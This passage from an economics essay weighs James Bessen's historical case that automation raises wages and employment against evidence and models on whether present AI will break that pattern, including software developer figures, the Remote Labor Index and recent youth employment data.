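These findings qualify Bessen's optimism because they show that workers can lose earnings even when automation causes no mass unemployment. They also weaken some of his earlier evidence. His 2016 study of occupations measured automation by computer use, but spikes in computer spending, unlike spikes in automation spending, caused no loss of earnings. Computer use may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of automation.

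In the study's summary for policymakers, Bessen and his co-authors stress that firms that automate grow faster than others, both before and after automating, and argue that this is hard to reconcile with automation causing outright job losses. But that comparison partly reflects which firms choose to automate. Public Policy Institute's *Automation and Employment* (2025), a Portuguese summary of the published article, reports that automation reduced employment by about 20 percent after four years at firms with fewer than 500 workers. Employment at larger firms did not fall significantly. Automation does seem to have reduced employment at the smaller firms, though a study of individual firms cannot rule out that jobs appeared elsewhere in the economy.

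### Policies for people who change jobs

Bessen's proposals in 2015 follow from his theory of skills. He praises a plan by American warehouse and logistics associations for a national centre to certify what people learn at work. A certificate would show other employers what an ordinary worker can do, as a reputation does for a star designer. The plan also includes sharing information between firms to standardise technology and skills, and retraining people from other occupations. MHI, one of the associations, already encourages specialised courses at high schools and colleges.

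After the Dutch study, Bessen and his co-authors focused more on how workers move between jobs. They suggest retraining, relocation help and temporary income support. They also criticise noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. In the Boston University interview, Bessen says it will take decades to move away from a system in which people finish their education by 21, or even 16, and expect it to last their whole career.

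The certificates and freedom to change employers that Bessen proposes make skills worth more to workers, but they also make it easier for firms to hire people whose training a rival paid for. Bessen says that firms hesitate to train people who may leave, so his policies may work best if workers or governments pay for more of the training. He and his co-authors do not estimate how much of their losses the Dutch workers would recover with retraining or relocation help. Older workers, who lost the most, have the fewest years left to benefit from a new skill.

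Mass unemployment would call for different policies. Retraining and relocation help only if there are jobs to move to, and temporary support helps only if the worker will eventually earn a wage again. If machines reduced the total number of jobs, governments would have to support people with no prospect of work, which is why some who expect this favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In 2020, Bessen and his co-authors thought that mass unemployment was at least several decades away and that governments would do better to help workers who were already losing income.

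## Whether the historical pattern holds for present AI

Bessen has made much the same argument about AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the abstract for a January 2025 talk in a United Nations series on AI, he argued that machines rarely take over whole jobs, that the tasks left to people become more valuable, and that lower prices often raise demand enough to increase employment (AI for Good, *What will AI do to our work?*).

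In the talk, according to the ILO's *How reskilling for AI could unlock new and better jobs*, he again called for education throughout working life and for new skills to lead to higher pay. He added that new technology had worked best where workers helped introduce it.

Bessen told Charter that computers have been automating knowledge work since the 1950s, so he does not see AI as the first threat to office jobs. Computers started with routine tasks that people could program. AI can now help with less routine ones, though he called even that "pretty difficult".

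### Software developers

Programming is a good test of this view because AI is good at it and developers adopted AI early. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. He measures productivity as the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. It grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew faster still, by about 9.3 percent a year.

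The number of developers grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of productivity growth. With output growing 9.3 percent a year, the number of developers grows about 5 percent a year at the earlier rate of productivity growth and about 3 percent at the later rate. So if AI makes developers more productive and output does not grow faster in response, hiring slows.

Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic enough to protect jobs. The recent figures are consistent with that, but he calls them "only suggestive." Output can also grow for reasons unrelated to cheaper software, such as a larger economy or a rush to invest in AI products.

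He also points out that output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while jobs multiplied, and he finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent" more would have the opposite effect. But the earlier gain took 22 years. If AI brings the next 50 percent in two or three years, customers may need longer than that to find uses for the extra software. In his model of demand, customers respond to a lower price immediately, so the model leaves out this delay.

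Bessen describes two ways software developers could lose work. Customers might stop wanting new or better software, just as their demand for cloth was eventually met, or AI might produce software without any human labour. For the near future, he expects people to keep designing products and checking that the software matches the design. He also concedes that occupations where demand is less elastic "might be at risk of substantial loss of jobs", but does not name any.

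### Why AI might break the pattern

In 2015 Bessen had already allowed that a sufficiently capable machine might break the historical pattern. He cited Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and retired computer scientist, among those who expected computers to become smarter than people within a decade or so and then replace workers on a massive scale. "Perhaps they are right", Bessen wrote, but many computer scientists were sceptical. His own doubts were mostly about work that depends on human contact. Financial advisers reassured clients when markets fell, even if software could pick the shares. Software could also make a prognosis, but it lacked the bedside manner to guide a patient through a difficult choice. Computer scientists, he wrote, did not expect computers to acquire such abilities soon.

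This part of the 2015 article holds up least well today. Frey and Osborne, who once counted social skills among the main obstacles to automation, now think machines can handle much online social interaction. Many people will still prefer a human adviser or doctor, but that preference protects jobs less than a machine's inability to do them would, because some customers will switch to a machine if it is cheap enough.

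The case against Bessen starts with the tasks that machines leave to people. A power loom could weave cloth but not sell it, so people still did the selling. A general AI system that has learned one part of an office job may soon learn the next. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, gives an example from his own profession. In Furman (2026), *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, he writes that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI over 20 of the council's staff economists. As the title implies, he does not think AI could do the chair's job. Economists would therefore appear in a census as a partially automated occupation, even though the junior staff's jobs would be fully automated.

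AI may also become able to do the new jobs that Bessen expects to appear. In his examples, people moved into work that machines could not yet do, as when typesetters became designers. If AI can do the new work from the start or soon after, cheaper products may still increase demand without creating many jobs.

Finally, AI may spread faster than people can retrain. This worry is central to the best-known forecast of large job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the forecast has not yet failed, though both Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have since walked back their predictions about jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with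 'seniorization.'*

Forecasts of AI's effect on unemployment range from 0.5 to 20 percent. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* attributes the spread to disagreement over how capable AI will become and how quickly the economy will adopt it. Bessen's history is mainly evidence about the speed of adoption. Firms have usually taken years to reorganise around a new machine, which gives workers time to adjust, but that is little evidence of what AI will be able to do.

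### When machines can do all essential work

Economists have modelled what would happen if the opposing case were right. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, which growth depends on, and "supplementary" tasks, which it can do without. As computing power expands, machines take over every bottleneck task. People may keep some supplementary tasks because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

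Output then depends on computing power and labour added together. In simplified form, let *C* be the amount of computing power, *L* the hours people work, *k* the computing power needed to reproduce one hour of work, and *p* what a unit of computing power produces:

output = *p* × (*C* + *kL*)

hourly wage = *p* × *k*

labour's share of income = *kL* / (*C* + *kL*)

The hourly wage equals the cost of having a computer do the same work, because nobody would pay more than that. If *C* equals *kL*, workers receive half of all income. If *C* grows to 99 times *kL*, they receive 1 percent, even though everyone still works and the hourly wage has not changed. Labour's share of income also approaches zero in the full model.

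Restrepo's result could hold without mass unemployment. He writes that much of today's work "may never be automated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bessen could therefore be right that people keep their jobs, even if nearly all the gains from growth go to the owners of computers.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a wider range of outcomes by ranking tasks by complexity. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move on to, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point, when automation frees workers faster than the economy builds up the capital to employ them. Partial automation therefore does not guarantee good wages, even if it preserves jobs. Neither model gives a date, and both depend on assumptions about machines that evidence from nineteenth-century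 weaving cannot test.

### New tasks have been keeping up less well

Even before generative AI, there was reason to doubt that new work always makes up for automation. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) compared the loss of tasks to machines with the creation of new tasks for people in the United States since 1947. They call the loss "displacement", a word Bessen uses differently, and the creation "reinstatement".

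They could not observe displacement or reinstatement directly, so they inferred both from the share of each industry's income that went to workers. After allowing for changes in wages and the price of capital, they counted a fall in that share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

| Period | Effect of displacement on demand for labour, per year | Effect of reinstatement, per year |
|---|---|---|
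| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

Automation and new tasks almost cancelled each other out in the first period. In the second, automation was faster and new tasks made up for only half of it. Employment still grew after 1987, so the estimates are not evidence of technological unemployment, but they do show that the balance Bessen finds in history can shift within a few decades. The Economic Policy Institute's objection about pay also applies to these estimates, since workers' share of income can also fall because employers gain bargaining power. Acemoglu does not expect AI to transform work soon either. The Carnegie Endowment's chart of the debate lists him among "the patient", and Amodei and Korinek among "the alarmed".

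### From tasks to whole projects

Bessen's premise that people will have tasks left to do has become easier to test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The agents received the same brief and files as a professional had, and evaluators judged whether their work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

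Each project in the index is a complete piece of paid work made up of many tasks. The rise in the share of projects AI can complete therefore counts against the idea that AI can only help with single steps, leaving a person to put them together. That idea held for nearly every project in 2025, but now holds for fewer than three in five.

Completing a project is still only part of a freelancer's job, which also includes finding clients, working out what those clients want and answering for mistakes. The index leaves out work that requires dealing with a client or a team. More than half of the AI's results fall short, so someone has to check them all to find the good ones. The index also does not measure how many more projects clients would order at a lower price.

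It can still show how much demand would have to grow. If AI took over 41.3 percent of all such projects, including any new ones, and people did the rest, clients would have to order 70 percent more projects (1 / 0.587 ≈ 1.70) to leave freelancers with as much work as before. At 2.5 percent, an increase of under 3 percent would have been enough. At 90 percent, clients would have to order ten times as many. Higher demand can save jobs at any of these levels, but it has to grow much more as AI improves.

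### The employment data so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study, provides the most detailed evidence on who has been affected. It uses payroll records from the company ADP, covering millions of US workers. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, and tracks employment by age.

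In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen extended their analysis to June of that year in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

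The 19 percent measures the gap between young people's employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs, not the number of jobs lost. Some young people who would have become programmers or accountants may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which would be displacement in Bessen's sense. Such a shift would widen the gap from both sides by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second.

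Other results from the study also fit Bessen's argument. It found no widespread job losses. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly used AI to support their work, but fell among young workers where people mainly used it to automate tasks. Employment also grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, as one would expect if the tasks left to people were becoming more valuable. However, base pay had hardly responded, so there is little sign yet of the higher wages that more valuable tasks should bring.

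The results for young workers are harder to fit into his account. Firms mostly hired fewer of them and did not dismiss more. Bessen thinks people learn new technology mainly at work, but people who can't get hired can't learn that way. Lichtenberg's article on research by the consultancy PwC describes a related problem, in which employers still advertise entry-level jobs but ask for things beginners don't have. The Dutch study of automating firms would have missed this kind of harm because it followed only people who already had jobs.

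It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it persisted when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and rising interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrank when they accounted for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Erik Brynjolfsson sees "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expects AI to affect entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which summarises an interview with the Washington Post.

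A November 2026 report from two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covers white-collar workers of all ages. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the groups extended the 2005–2019 growth trend and found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million the trend implied. The gap of 1.5 million comes mostly from hires that firms never made, and its size depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, a figure that does not depend on that assumption.

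The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so growth elsewhere again outweighed losses in one part of the labour market. But this time the losses were in white-collar work. In Bessen's figures for 1982 to 2012, office work, which used computers heavily, grew while manufacturing shrank. If white-collar work keeps shrinking as AI spreads, he can no longer cite that pattern as evidence that computer use accompanies job growth.

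AI is unlikely to explain the whole fall, which began only five months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Company announcements are not conclusive evidence either. Some firms that blame layoffs on AI seem to be freeing up money to invest in it or correcting earlier over-hiring, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. SIEPR adds that human resources executives see AI's effect more in merged roles and reduced hiring than in layoffs.

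Some studies point the other way. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), as described in a Brookings review, found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. They used the government's monthly household survey, which has too few respondents to give reliable results for narrow age groups. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one are not counted in any occupation. The result is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs of exposed workers, but it could easily miss a fall in hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in the same review, found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but this larger fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.
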